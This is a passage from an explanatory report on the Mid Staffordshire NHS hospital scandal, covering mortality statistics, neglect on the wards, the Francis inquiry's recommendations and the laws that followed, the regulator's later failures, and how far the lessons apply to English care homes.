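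A high ratio therefore does not prove that care is bad, as Jarman himself accepted, but that was no reason to stay away from the wards. Dr Foster advised hospitals with high ratios to check their data and then consider the quality of their care, and the Trust put most of its effort into checking the data. *Data blindness* (Whitfield, 2009) described the Trust as preoccupied with disputes about coding while it ignored complaints and patient feedback. Later experience suggests that false alarms would not necessarily have overwhelmed anyone. By August 2010 the regulators had closed 87 mortality alerts from across England. Only eight had needed further action, and all eight were about the Trust.

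### How many patients died because of poor care?

In March 2009 newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 more patients had died at the Trust than expected over three years. The Healthcare Commission had included this range in a draft of its report but left it out of the published version. The Independent's *The hospital of death* warned that it was impossible to know how many of the excess deaths were due to substandard care. Later accounts repeated the number without the warning. On the day of Francis's second report, even the fact-checking organisation Full Fact wrote of failings that had "resulted in up to 1200 deaths".

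Excess deaths are calculated by subtracting expected deaths from observed deaths. Jarman's figures for the first inquiry give an excess of 492 for the three years from April 2005, while his updated figures for the public inquiry give 400. The number of observed deaths was almost the same in both, so the excess fell mainly because the model raised its estimate of expected deaths.

Subtracting expected deaths from actual deaths also does not separate avoidable deaths from unavoidable ones. The expected figure reflects what usually happens in English hospitals, and some patients in every hospital die because of mistakes, so a hospital can score 100 and still have avoidable deaths. In 2008/09 the Trust's ratio fell to 92, which is 70 fewer deaths than expected, but this does not mean that the hospital saved 70 lives. The Commission was still finding unacceptable care there in September 2008.

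Jarman told the inquiry that experts would have to read the notes of every patient who died to count avoidable deaths. In 2010 Francis concluded that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number from the statistics. Some patients very probably died because of poor care. The Commission found cases in which staff had missed signs of deterioration after surgery, and others in which patients had died from blood clots that the Trust had no effective arrangements to prevent. But nobody knows how many patients died because of poor care, and the case against the hospital does not depend on the number.

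### Call bells and heart monitors

Patients and relatives told the Healthcare Commission that call buzzers on the hospital's emergency assessment unit often sounded for up to 40 minutes without an answer. Nurses on Ward 11 told one woman to use her buzzer, although she was paralysed and could not press it. When somebody else pressed it for her, often nobody came. The national survey found slow responses to the call button in 2005 and again in 2007.

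Some accounts of the scandal state that untrained nurses switched off the heart monitors. The Commission's report supports this, but varies on how often it happened. The summary describes the monitors on the emergency assessment unit as being turned off "on occasions". In the detailed chapter, senior nurses admitted that staff "often" turned them off, or did without them when a patient needed one, because they had not learned to use them. Wired-Gov's *Healthcare Commission highlights “appalling” emergency care at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust*, an announcement of the findings, states simply that the monitors were turned off because nurses did not know how to use them.

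The unit had ten beds with monitors. The staff who opened it in 2004 had learned to use them, but managers later found it hard to release anyone from the wards for training, and no training had taken place for about two years. A senior nurse visiting from another department heard an alarm and found that the nurses did not know why it was sounding. A man admitted with a heart attack in October 2007 said that his monitor's alarm went off when his blood pressure fluctuated, and that nobody came to check on him.

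Pumps that control the flow of intravenous fluids stood unused on the drip stands. During one night shift, investigators looked at 20 drips and found only two running on time. A dehydrated patient was due to receive a litre over eight hours from 8.45 am, but the bag was still running at 10 pm. After the Commission raised the problem, more drips ran on time, which suggests that staff could have used the pumps earlier if somebody had shown them how and checked. The paging system that called the resuscitation team to a cardiac arrest failed several times in 2007, and staff had to use mobile phones instead.

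The paper warning system worked no better than the alarms. Nurses were meant to add up a score from measurements such as pulse and breathing rate, and to call a doctor if the total was too high. Investigators found simple adding errors, and high scores that should have led to a referral but didn't. Some equipment was broken, and some required training the nurses did not have. The call bells mostly worked and anybody could understand them, but they helped only if a member of staff was free and willing to come.

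### Why good news counted for more

In the letter that opens his 2013 report, Francis listed causes of the wider system's failure to react, including a habit of weighing good news more heavily than signs of trouble, a failure to share concerns, and an assumption that monitoring or intervening was somebody else's job. The NHS had also lost much of its institutional knowledge through repeated reorganisation. The newly merged health authority and primary care trust did not inherit everything their predecessors had known about Stafford.

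The Trust's application for foundation trust status shows several of these causes. The health authority told the Department of Health that it supported the application and did not mention the mortality ratio. Cynthia Bower, the authority's chief executive at the time, said that nobody had asked for a judgement on quality and that the ratio was public anyway. According to the minutes of a meeting with Monitor in October 2007, the authority's finance director, Peter Shanahan, confirmed that there were no concerns about quality. Shanahan doubted that the authority would have put it that way, because it did have concerns about infections. Either way, Monitor could reasonably have taken the authority's silence as a good sign, while the authority assumed that Monitor already knew.

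*Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2014), published after the inquiry, calls this kind of behaviour "comfort-seeking" and contrasts it with "problem-sensing". It draws on interviews, surveys, board minutes and more than 650 hours of observation on wards. People in comfort-seeking organisations want reassurance. They collect a narrow range of data, concentrate on showing outsiders that they meet the requirements, and may treat staff who raise concerns as troublemakers. People in problem-sensing organisations look for weaknesses, using many sources, including informal ones such as conversations with staff and unannounced visits to wards.

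The label suits the Trust's leaders well, even though they had the tools of a problem-sensing organisation, such as monitoring software, incident forms, a risk register, audits and a group that reviewed deaths. They mostly used these to show that nothing was seriously wrong, or did not act on what they learned. The distinction is harder to apply before a scandal than after one, since every board receives some reassuring reports. Perhaps the best test is whether directors go and look at the ward when they receive bad news.

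Carl Macrae's *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters* (2014) focuses more on warnings that are hard to interpret when they arrive. He argued that recognising them depends on what organisations notice and pass on, and above all on what they assume and ignore. He recommended that organisations actively look for signs of what they don't know, keep an up-to-date list of the specific failures they fear, and investigate and publish the causes of risks that affect the whole system.

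Macrae's account explains the reaction to the mortality ratio better than the reaction to the call bells. The ratio was ambiguous, and its meaning depended on what else people knew. A bell that rings for 40 minutes is a clear signal to anyone on the ward, but it can become a weak one when it reaches a board as part of a total under "quality of care". Shanahan told the inquiry that the ratio had not unduly worried him because there was no other evidence of a problem. Other evidence did exist, but the nurses' reports were inside the Trust and some of the complaint files were with the Commission.

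## What did the inquiry recommend, and what came of it?

Francis sorted his 290 recommendations into five themes: fundamental standards, openness, nursing, leadership and information. Some needed new laws or changes at national bodies such as the CQC. In many others, he asked hospital boards and staff to work differently, and he urged them to start at once instead of waiting for the government. Ministers turned some into laws that also apply to care homes. They rejected others, and NHS leaders later abandoned one they had begun to carry out.

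### What Francis asked for

Francis found that hospitals' existing standards were confused, both in their purpose and in how regulators enforced them, according to *The Francis Report* (Thorlby, Smith and colleagues, 2014), a study for the Nuffield Trust, a health policy charity. He proposed fundamental standards, a minimum below which care must never fall, and wanted the CQC to enforce them. A service that could not meet them should not continue, and a breach that killed or seriously harmed a patient should be a crime. He also recommended that staff report failures, that managers tell them what came of their reports, and that boards publish their failures as well as their successes.

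Several recommendations match particular events at Stafford. The Trust had withheld a consultant's critical report from a coroner, and Francis recommended a legal duty of candour, requiring a provider to tell patients or their families when its care had caused death or serious injury. Nobody had judged whether the Trust's departing chair and chief executive had met the standards of their jobs, so he recommended a "fit and proper" test for directors, with the power to disqualify those who failed. Complaints about soiled beds had reached the board as totals under vague headings. He asked trusts to learn from every complaint, formal or not, and to give commissioners and local councillors detailed, timely information about complaints.

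On nursing, Francis wanted employers to assess applicants' values and ward managers to spend their time with patients and staff instead of in an office. He asked the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes evidence-based guidance for the NHS, to produce tools for working out the minimum staffing a ward needs. He did not propose a fixed ratio of patients to nurses, despite the harm that staff cuts had done. For older patients, he asked for reliable arrangements for food and drink, an end to discharges in the middle of the night, and regular ward rounds in which nurses talk to patients and those close to them.

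The recommendations on information deal most directly with technology. Francis wanted staff to record routine observations such as pulse and temperature automatically where possible, so that everyone on the ward could see them immediately. He wanted patients to be able to read their electronic records and add comments, and health professionals to design the systems with patient groups. The software should also have "a facility to alert supervisors where actions which might be expected have not occurred". Francis was writing about hospital records rather than bedside sensors, but software that detects a missed task and alerts someone is a form of automated monitoring.

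Francis was more cautious about what data could do for a regulator. The CQC kept a Quality and Risk Profile on each provider, a collection of data that helped it judge where problems were likely. Francis wanted regulators to have better information sooner, but he wrote that the profile was not to be regarded as "a potential substitute for active regulatory oversight by inspectors". The "good" rating that the Healthcare Commission gave the Trust in October 2008 was a strong example of why data could not replace inspection.

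### What became law

The government published its full response, *Hard Truths*, in November 2013. By its own count it accepted 281 of the 290 recommendations, 57 of them only in principle and 20 only in part. The main legal result was the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014, which contain the fundamental standards. These standards cover areas including dignity, consent, food and drink, staffing and complaints, and they apply to every provider that has to register with the CQC, care homes as well as hospitals. The rules on candour and on directors applied to NHS bodies from November 2014, and all the rules applied to all providers from April 2015.

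Regulation 12 requires providers to give care safely, which includes assessing the risks to each person, doing all that is reasonably practicable to reduce them, and ensuring that staff are competent and equipment is safe. If a breach causes avoidable harm, or exposes someone to a significant risk of it, the CQC can prosecute the provider, and the court can impose an unlimited fine. The same applies to failures over food and drink. A provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. Previously, the CQC could generally prosecute only after a provider had ignored a warning notice. The Trust left untrained nurses in charge of heart monitors for two years, and a hospital that did so now would probably find it hard to defend itself.

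The board's failures at Stafford fall more naturally under Regulation 17, on good governance. It requires providers to have systems to check quality and reduce risks, to keep accurate and complete records of each person's care, and to seek and act on feedback. A board that recorded a danger on its risk register and left it there for a year would probably be in breach. Breaching the regulation is a crime only if a provider refuses to send the CQC a written report on its governance when asked. The CQC's usual remedies are a warning notice, conditions on the provider's registration and, in the worst cases, cancelling the registration.

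Regulation 20 sets out the duty of candour, which requires providers to be open with people about their care. It also sets out a procedure for a "notifiable safety incident". Once a provider knows that one has happened, it must tell the person or their representative as soon as reasonably practicable, give a true account of what it knows, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. It must then put this in writing. Failing to notify someone is an offence with a fine of up to £2,500.

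The threshold for such an incident is higher in a care home than in an NHS hospital. An NHS body must notify people of unintended incidents that could result in, or appear to have resulted in, death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. For other providers, including most care homes, the incident must appear to have caused death, lasting impairment, prolonged pain or a similarly serious injury, or must require treatment to prevent one. Much of what patients went through at Stafford would probably fall outside both definitions. For example, the specific procedure does not apply to a woman who suffers through a forty-minute wait for a bedpan unless her skin breaks down or her distress lasts.

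The test for directors, in Regulation 5, requires them to be of good character, to have the necessary competence and experience, and not to have been responsible for serious misconduct or mismanagement in health or social care. It applies to companies and charities that run care homes as well as to NHS trusts. The provider itself judges whether its directors pass, and the CQC mostly checks that it followed a proper process. Francis had wanted a power to bar directors from working elsewhere, but no one has it. The barrister Tom Kark, who reviewed the test for the government in 2019, concluded that it did not stop unsuitable directors from moving between organisations. NHS England, which then ran the health service, responded in 2023 with stricter checks and shared records for NHS board members. In July 2025 the government promised a law to bar senior NHS managers who commit serious misconduct,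 but neither measure was designed for the owners of care homes.

A separate law, the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, created criminal offences of ill-treatment and wilful neglect. The American doctor Don Berwick had recommended them in a 2013 review of patient safety, which the government commissioned after the inquiry. It was already a crime to neglect people who lacked the mental capacity to make their own decisions, but the law did not cover most patients who were confused only by pain or too weak to get up. Section 20 of the Act makes it an offence for any paid care worker to ill-treat or wilfully neglect someone in their care, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The prosecution does not have to show that harm resulted, but it must show that the neglect was deliberate or reckless, so an honest mistake is not an offence.

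Section 21 makes the organisation liable as well, if the way it managed its activities was a gross breach of its duty of care and made the neglect more likely. The court can fine it and order it to put things right or publicise its conviction. Both offences cover adult social care, so they apply in care homes. At Stafford, the nurses who ignored bells because they were busy elsewhere would not obviously have been guilty of "wilful" neglect. This makes it harder to convict the organisation too, because its liability depends on an individual worker having committed neglect.

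### What ministers refused or dropped

Francis recommended a register of healthcare support workers, who do much of the washing, feeding and lifting. Only people on the register could have been paid to give hands-on care in a hospital or care home. It was one of the few recommendations to mention care homes, where these workers give most of the care. The government refused, arguing that a register of more than a million people would be bureaucratic and would not in itself ensure good care.

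Ministers asked the journalist Camilla Cavendish to look at training instead. She proposed that support workers in health and social care should earn a certificate before working without supervision, and employers began using the Care Certificate in April 2015. The employer decides whether a worker has passed. A government service can bar people who harm vulnerable adults from this kind of work, but support workers, unlike nurses, have no professional regulator to set standards and hear complaints.

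The government accepted the recommendation on staffing and then dropped most of it. NICE published guidance for adult hospital wards in July 2014. It set no nurse-to-patient ratio, but advised managers to look for signs of trouble when a nurse had more than eight patients during the day, because the evidence linked that workload to a greater risk of harm. In June 2015 NHS England stopped NICE's work on other settings, including emergency departments. It said it would continue the work itself as part of wider improvements, and would look at the whole team instead of nurses alone. Francis publicly objected. Critics suspected the real reason was the cost of extra nurses, which is plausible, since the NHS was then trying to spend less on agency staff.

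Regulation 18 still requires every provider, including care homes, to employ "sufficient" staff, but doesn't specify a number. Scotland went somewhat further with a staffing law, in force since April 2024, that covers care services as well as the NHS, though it also sets no fixed ratios.

The government rejected two recommendations about commissioners. According to the Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report*, a summary of the inquiry and the government's response, Francis wanted commissioners to have powers like a regulator's to intervene in failing services. The government replied that they should enforce their contracts and leave standards to the regulators. It also refused to let them take over individual complaints, arguing that providers should have a chance to settle a complaint before it goes to the ombudsman. Both reasons are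 coherent, but the decisions leave commissioners depending on others to tell them about poor care, much as the South Staffordshire Primary Care Trust had done.

Ministers also declined to impose a legal duty of candour on individual doctors and nurses. They feared that the threat of prosecution would make staff less open, and left professional regulators to write candour into their codes.

### Did hospitals change?

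A year after the inquiry reported, Thorlby and colleagues studied how acute hospital trusts in England had responded. They received 53 responses to an electronic survey, read the board papers of 37 trusts, and interviewed 48 people, mostly senior staff, at five hospitals. Many leaders had begun to improve complaints handling and staffing before 2013, and they said Francis's report had given this work more impetus. Some trusts were collecting quality data for each ward, often in real time, or had started sending their own staff to review one another's wards.

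The leaders also described problems similar to those Francis had found. Some found regulators punitive, and several said that outside bodies now demanded so much evidence of quality that collecting it had become a burden. They felt a strong tension between hiring more nurses and balancing their budgets. They accepted that many staff might still not feel comfortable raising concerns. Francis, who advised the researchers, was most troubled by reports that national bodies still reacted oppressively when hospitals missed financial targets. The study provides little evidence about patients' experience because it relied largely on managers' accounts of their own organisations. Trusts that were proud of their response may also have been more likely to take part.

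Ministers were more confident. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the department cited its progress report of February 2015, in which it judged that work on the overwhelming majority of the recommendations was complete or had made substantial progress. This was a measure of whether officials had acted, not of whether care had improved. By then the Trust no longer existed. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had announced its dissolution in February 2014, and neighbouring trusts took over its two hospitals.

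Later assessments are less favourable. In *Ten years after the Francis Inquiry Report* (2023), Smith and Thorlby credited the NHS with clearer standards, public reporting of staffing levels, and doctors readier to talk to patients about mistakes. They also pointed to new scandals in maternity and mental health care, staff shortages across health and social care, and a "no noise" approach in which managers played down pressure on services. They concluded that there had been some progress but the diagnosis was in many respects unchanged. Their article is a short expert commentary, not a new study, though the later scandals are a matter of record.

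Francis reached a similar view. He had asked every organisation in health care to report on its progress each year. In his 2024 *Expert Report of Sir Robert Francis KC*, written for the inquiry into the murders of babies by the nurse Lucy Letby at a hospital in Chester, he said that these reviews had "effectively petered out". Regulations and policies now called for honesty and candour, he wrote, but it was open to question whether everyone applied them. He suggested grouping the recommendations of successive inquiries by theme and tracking them together.

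Part of the difficulty may have been the number of recommendations. Some of the hospital leaders Thorlby and colleagues consulted had found Francis's report unhelpfully long and wanted him to say what mattered most. The Nuffield Trust's *The Francis Public Inquiry Report* (2013) had suggested starting with standards for the care of vulnerable older patients. Evidence published by the Thirlwall Inquiry (the Letby inquiry) describes how Britain's air accident investigators changed their practice for a similar reason. In the 1980s and 1990s they made hundreds of recommendations, many quite prescriptive. They now describe the risk and the result they want, and let the recipient work out the solution. Francis replied to his critics that the problems at Stafford had no simple solutions. That is true, but a hospital with 290 recommendations may find it easier to tick them off than to decide which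 will help its patients.

### Hourly rounds

The recommendation for regular ward rounds is a good test of the inquiry's effect, because researchers observed how nurses carried it out on the wards. Francis had asked for regular "interaction and engagement" between nurses and patients. Hospitals adopted an American method called intentional rounding, in which a nurse visits every patient, usually once an hour, with a checklist. The nurse checks the patient's position, pain, personal needs such as going to the toilet, and whether their belongings are within reach. The nurse also asks whether they need anything else, says when someone will be back, and signs a form.

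As Leamy, Sims and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intentional rounding*, a private consultancy firm developed the method in the United States, where patient satisfaction scores affected hospitals' funding. English hospitals adopted it between 2011 and 2014, some of them before Francis recommended it. The prime minister, David Cameron, told directors of nursing to adopt it or explain why not, and many took this as an order. There was little good evidence that it worked in America, and hospitals received no central guidance on how to introduce it.

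Leamy and colleagues surveyed English hospital trusts in 2015. Of the 108 that replied, 105 had at least partly introduced the rounds. They then studied six wards in three trusts, half of them for older people, and interviewed 138 staff, patients and relatives. Researchers shadowed 39 nurses on day and night shifts and watched 240 rounds. They wanted to find out whether the rounds worked in any of eight ways suggested by earlier publications, such as giving nurses time to care, making them more visible, or helping them to anticipate needs before patients rang.

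Nurses filled in the form for 86% of the rounds. They attended at least partly to the patient's personal needs in 26% of rounds and asked about pain in 26%. They checked that things were within reach in 23%, a precaution that would have helped the Stafford patients whose meals and water were left out of reach. They asked a closing question such as "Is there anything else I can do for you?" in only 9%, although one trust's form did not include it. Some nurses said they avoided the question because they would not have time to deal with the answer.

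The forms were also unreliable. Six of the 33 ward nurses interviewed said they or their colleagues had signed for rounds before doing them or without doing them. The researchers saw nurses complete forms for patients who were asleep or away from their beds, and for patients who were awake beside them but whom they had not spoken to. Yet all 17 senior managers said the main benefit of rounding was the written evidence it produced. At one trust, managers told nurses to record the real time of each visit, even if it was late. Staff there thought the records had become more accurate, and they wanted the trust to see how rarely they could get to each patient.

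The researchers found partial support for two of the eight explanations. The checklist made care somewhat more consistent, which helped new and temporary staff, and signing the form made nurses feel accountable. The evidence was inconclusive for two others and minimal for the remaining four, including the idea that rounds gave nurses time to care. Patients and relatives found regular checks reassuring. The sample of six wards was small, and there were few wards without rounding for comparison because nearly every trust had adopted it. Nurses may also have checked on patients while washing them or giving medicines, so patients were not always neglected when a question was missed. But being observed would normally make people more careful, and most rounds still left out most of the checks. The forms were nearly complete despite this, so they were poor evidence that anyone had asked patients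 how they were.

### The regulator's own failures

The Health Foundation quotes Francis's finding that the CQC, then only a few years old, had a "defensive, institutional instinct to attack those who criticise it". The government strengthened the CQC with chief inspectors for hospitals and for adult social care, larger inspection teams with specialist knowledge, and new ratings for hospitals and care homes. But the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned soon after the inquiry that passing an inspection can lead people to leave problems unaddressed, and that responsibility for good care lies with the staff and leaders on the spot.

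In 2021 the CQC announced a strategy of relying less on a fixed inspection timetable and more on data to decide when services needed a visit. It reorganised its staff, introduced a single assessment framework for every kind of service, and moved its work onto a new computer system, the regulatory platform, which included a website where providers were to submit information.

By 2024 the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), was in serious trouble. The government asked Penny Dash, a doctor who chaired an NHS board in London, to review it, and she published her findings that July and October in *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*. The CQC carried out roughly 7,000 inspections and assessments in 2023, down from about 15,000 in 2019. About one in five of the places it could rate had never been rated, and others had gone years without a new rating.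 It had lost specialists because of the reorganisation. Dash heard of inspectors who had never been inside a hospital before, and of a care home inspector who had never met a person with dementia.

The computer system made matters worse. Providers struggled to log in and upload documents, and inspectors struggled to write up their findings, so reports came out late. In January 2025 the CQC's new chief executive, Julian Hartley, told MPs that about 500 reports were stuck in the system. Dash found that the CQC calculated some current ratings partly from inspections several years old, without making this clear. A family choosing a care home could therefore have relied on a rating that nobody had recently checked, just as the people of Stafford had relied on a rating based largely on the hospital's self-assessment.

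Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said in July 2024 that the CQC was not fit for purpose. It has since restored chief inspectors with expertise in their own sectors, and in October 2025 it consulted on replacing the single framework with a separate one for each kind of service. The effect of the 2021 strategy was close to what Francis had warned against, because inspectors made far fewer visits and the software meant to help them hindered their work. The strategy did not propose to do away with inspectors, however, and using data to choose which services to visit is sensible. Electronic records have also caused problems in hospitals. HSSIB, which investigates safety incidents in the NHS, found enough cases in its own past work to publish a review of them, *Patient safety issues associated with electronic patient record (EPR) systems* (2025).

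### The duty of candour under review

The government also reviewed the duty of candour after complaints that providers treated it as paperwork. The Department of Health and Social Care called for evidence in spring 2024 and published the responses that November. Only about two in five respondents thought the purpose of the duty was clear and well understood, and fewer thought providers complied with it properly. People who respond to such calls tend to have strong feelings, so the figures do not measure how often providers break the rule. But the responses gave no sign that openness had become the habit Francis had hoped for.

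A broader law, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, is now close to completion. It is popularly called the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium where 97 Liverpool supporters were fatally injured in a crush in 1989, after which the police covered up their own mistakes. Regulation 20 requires a provider to be candid with the person it has harmed. The Bill would also require public authorities and individual officials to be candid with investigators.

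The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a two-step duty. Authorities and officials must come forward if they think their actions, or information they hold, may be relevant to an inquiry or a coroner's investigation. They must then supply the information and help the investigator directs them to give, without favouring their own position. Failing to comply would be a criminal offence, as would misleading the public in seriously improper cases. Under the Bill, officials holding a report like the one the Trust withheld from the coroner in John Moore-Robinson's case would have to tell the coroner about it without being asked, and withholding it could be a crime.

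The duty covers public inquiries and inquests, and ministers could extend it by regulations to other investigations. According to Valerie Vaz MP's summary, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government plans to do this for serious healthcare incidents, including major maternity reviews. It is less clear how far the duty would apply to care homes. A council-run home is part of a public authority, but most homes in England are private and would come under the duty only if their work counted as a public responsibility. That is more likely where the council or the NHS pays for a resident's place.

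MPs approved the Bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, according to Lawless's (2026) Associated Press report, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*. An argument about how it should apply to the intelligence services had delayed it for months. Andy Burnham became prime minister the following week. As health secretary he had appointed Francis to hold the first inquiry, and in 2017 he had introduced an early version of the Bill. Lawless expected the House of Lords to pass it within weeks, but UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it in the Lords on 26 November. *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, a set of briefings by the law reform charity JUSTICE, includes one for the report stage in December 2026, when peers consider further amendments.

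## How far do findings about a hospital apply to care homes?

Francis did not claim in his 2013 report that his findings applied to care homes. He said only that there were "likely to be implications" for other sectors, and that he would not work out how the lessons might apply to privately run hospitals, general practice or the rest of the United Kingdom. He did not mention care homes at that point.

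Francis refused requests to investigate other places because he thought the inquiry would otherwise never end, but he did not accept that Stafford was an isolated case. Some of the people and organisations he had warned to expect criticism argued that Stafford was not evidence of similar problems elsewhere. He replied that the checks meant to catch such failures had not worked for years, which was alarming even if no other provider was as bad. He also pointed to reports of poor care elsewhere, including at Winterbourne View, a private hospital for people with learning disabilities. Others argued that high death rates and staff shortages were common, so Stafford's had not called for special action. Francis thought this was a reason for more concern.

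These replies make it likely that neglect occurs elsewhere, but they do not show that it has the same causes in a care home or that the same warnings would reveal it.

### How a care home differs from a hospital

Care homes are much smaller than hospitals. The average home for older people in the UK has 47 beds, according to *Caring Britain* (2026), a report by the listings website carehome.co.uk. Stafford Hospital had about 354. The manager of a small home can see every resident in a morning, so neglect is harder to hide from a manager who wants to know. But a small home may have only two or three people on duty at night, so very few people could witness neglect then.

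The advantage of small size is also shrinking. The number of care homes in England has fallen by 14% in a decade, according to Disability News Service's *‘Encouraging’ rise in homecare services, as number of care homes falls* (2026). The CQC noted in *Flux and fracture*, its October 2026 announcement of its annual report, that large homes now hold more of the beds and that institutional investors have been buying homes. The head office of a large chain learns about residents mainly from reports and totals, as the Trust's board did.

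Private ownership makes neglect in care homes easier to hide from the public. Commercial companies run 87% of the homes in *Caring Britain*, charities and other not-for-profits run 10%, and councils or the NHS run 3%. Francis could trace the Trust's job cuts through public bodies' papers, and local people could question its board. A private care company does not have to hold its board meetings in public, and the Freedom of Information Act does not generally apply to it.

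Care homes have to fill their beds, though they do not compete for foundation trust status as Stafford did. In mid-November 2025, 86.3% of care home beds in England were occupied, according to the government's *Adult social care in England monthly statistics December 2025* (2025). An owner with empty rooms has a reason to save on staff and to keep quiet about anything that might put families off. The CQC reports that providers are increasingly looking for residents who can pay their own fees. These residents usually have no commissioner to check on their care. At Stafford, the primary care trust had a contract and a duty to check, though it did so badly.

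Many care homes have no nurses on their staff, and doctors only visit. This makes it easier to miss a resident who is becoming ill. It is less clear whether it also makes neglect easier to hide. Stafford had doctors and nurses on site, and many of them still kept quiet. A visiting GP or district nurse does not work for the home's manager and so has less to lose by complaining, but is there for only a small part of the day.

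Care home residents usually stay far longer than hospital patients, often for the rest of their lives. Staff can get to know them, and a regular visitor can notice that someone is losing weight. But complaining is riskier for residents because they go on needing the same staff. Most of Stafford's patients eventually went home, where they or their relatives could complain without depending on the hospital's staff. A family that falls out with a care home may have to move a frail person somewhere else.

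Dementia makes hidden neglect more likely. At least two-thirds of care home residents have it (Cooper, Marston and colleagues, 2018, *Do care homes deliver person-centred care?*), compared with about a quarter of patients in hospital beds at the time of Francis's report. Someone with advanced dementia may not remember an hour's wait for the toilet, or may be unable to describe it.

Relatives therefore matter even more than they did at Stafford, where they supplied much of the evidence. Some visit a care home daily, but some residents have nobody to visit them. Visits do not always protect residents either. In *Relative-to-resident abuse in Norwegian nursing homes*, 45.6% of staff had seen a relative mistreat a resident in the past year. Most of this was arguing, shouting and unkind remarks, but 8.4% of staff had seen physical abuse.

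The greatest difference is in published data. Hospitals had mortality ratios and a national patient survey, and both gave early warnings about the Trust. Care homes have no national equivalent of either, and a single home has too few deaths for a reliable mortality ratio. Suppose 15 deaths are expected in a year at a home of average size, and 19 occur. The home's ratio is 127, the same as the Trust's in 2006/07. But if deaths occur independently, a home with ordinary care would have 19 or more deaths in about 18% of years by chance alone. The Trust's ratio was based on hundreds of deaths, so chance could hardly explain it.

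Families mostly have only CQC ratings to go on. Disability News Service reports that of the 3,783 homes the CQC had assessed since the start of 2024, 70% were rated good or outstanding, 27% required improvement and 3% were inadequate. England had nearly 15,000 care homes in 2017, so even though the number has since fallen, most homes have either an older rating or none.

### What the staffing figures leave out

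Staffing figures have improved. Vacancies across adult social care fell to 6.2% of posts in 2025/26, the lowest rate in a decade, and to 3.9% in care homes with nursing, according to Nursing in Practice's *Adult social care vacancies fall to decade low*. The CQC's *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* gives a vacancy rate of just under 5% for all care homes in 2024/25, half the rate three years earlier. A quarter of care home staff left their jobs in 2024/25. Turnover across the whole sector was 23.6% in 2025/26, according to Tomorrow's Care's *The Care Workers’ Charity Responds to Skills for Care’s Latest Workforce Report*.

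The vacancy rate is the share of an employer's planned posts that are unfilled. It does not show whether the employer has planned enough posts. When the Trust abolished empty posts in 2006, its vacancy rate would have improved while its wards stayed as short of nurses as before. A care home that plans for too few carers can also have no vacancies. *Social care’s improving workforce figures mask a growing concern*, a statement by Care England, which represents care providers, makes the different point that the figures do not show how employers have filled the posts. Employers recruited 105,000 workers from abroad in 2023/24 but only 30,000 in 2025/26, after the government tightened the rules and then closed the visa route to new care workers.

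High turnover could make poor care more or less likely to be noticed and reported. Chris Turner saw what was wrong in Stafford's emergency department partly because he had come from another hospital, and a home that replaces a quarter of its staff each year has many newcomers. But newcomers know the residents less well, and the staff who leave may be the ones who objected, as Helene Donnelly did. Staff at one home told CQC inspectors that new colleagues had three days' training and were then "thrown into a shift". Some overseas workers also depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country, so they risk more by complaining than Donnelly did.

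### Three scandals outside the NHS

The closest match to Stafford is Orchid View, a nursing home in West Sussex that opened in 2009 and closed two years later. It belonged to Southern Cross, then Britain's largest care home company, which collapsed in 2011 because it could not pay the rent on its homes. At a 2013 inquest into 19 residents' deaths, the coroner found that all 19 had received poor care and that neglect had contributed to five of the deaths. The inquest heard that residents were left soiled because there were too few staff, that residents were given wrong doses of medicine, and that call bells went unanswered or lay out of reach. The CQC had rated the home good in 2010. An administrator, Lisa Martin, went to the police and told the inquest that a manager had asked her to shred records of medication errors.

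Orchid View had a shortage of staff, a financially weak owner, a reassuring rating and an employee who went outside the organisation, all of which have parallels at Stafford. But standards at Stafford seem to have slipped gradually, whereas the coroner believed that the abuse at Orchid View began very early in the home's short life.

Operation Jasmine was a Gwent Police investigation, begun in 2005, into 63 deaths in care homes in south-east Wales. Prosecutors decided there was not enough evidence for manslaughter charges. Their case against one owner under health and safety law stopped in 2013 because he had suffered a serious brain injury in a burglary. Margaret Flynn's 2015 review for the Welsh Government described residents with deep pressure sores and owners who put their businesses before care. As at Stafford, several public bodies had dealings with the homes. But the Trust's directors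 were trying to balance a public budget, whereas the homes' owners stood to gain personally from spending less.

Winterbourne View, a hospital near Bristol, resembles Stafford least. In 2011 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret filming of staff slapping, dragging and taunting patients. Eleven staff admitted neglect or ill-treatment, and six went to prison. Francis mostly found neglect at Stafford, whereas this was deliberate cruelty. Lack of money does not explain it, since the hospital charged about £3,500 a week for each patient. As at Stafford, warnings failed to prompt action. Terry Bryan, a senior nurse, went to the BBC after telling managers and the CQC what was happening. Visitors could not go onto the wards, so relatives had little chance to see how patients were treated. Many patients stayed for over a year, which makes Winterbourne View more like a care home than Stafford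 was.

### What care home staff report

The scandals show how neglect came to light in a few extreme cases, but staff surveys are a better guide to how common it is. Cooper and colleagues carried out the largest such survey in England as part of MARQUE, a study of agitation and quality of life in people with dementia. Between July 2014 and October 2015 they recruited 92 care home units, each of which was a whole home or a part of one with its own staff, and 1,544 staff answered the questionnaire.

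The questionnaire listed ten acts that might be abusive or neglectful and six examples of good care. Staff reported how often in the past three months they had done or seen each one, on a scale from "never" to "all of the time". They did not have to decide whether an act counted as abuse, and they returned their answers in blank sealed envelopes.

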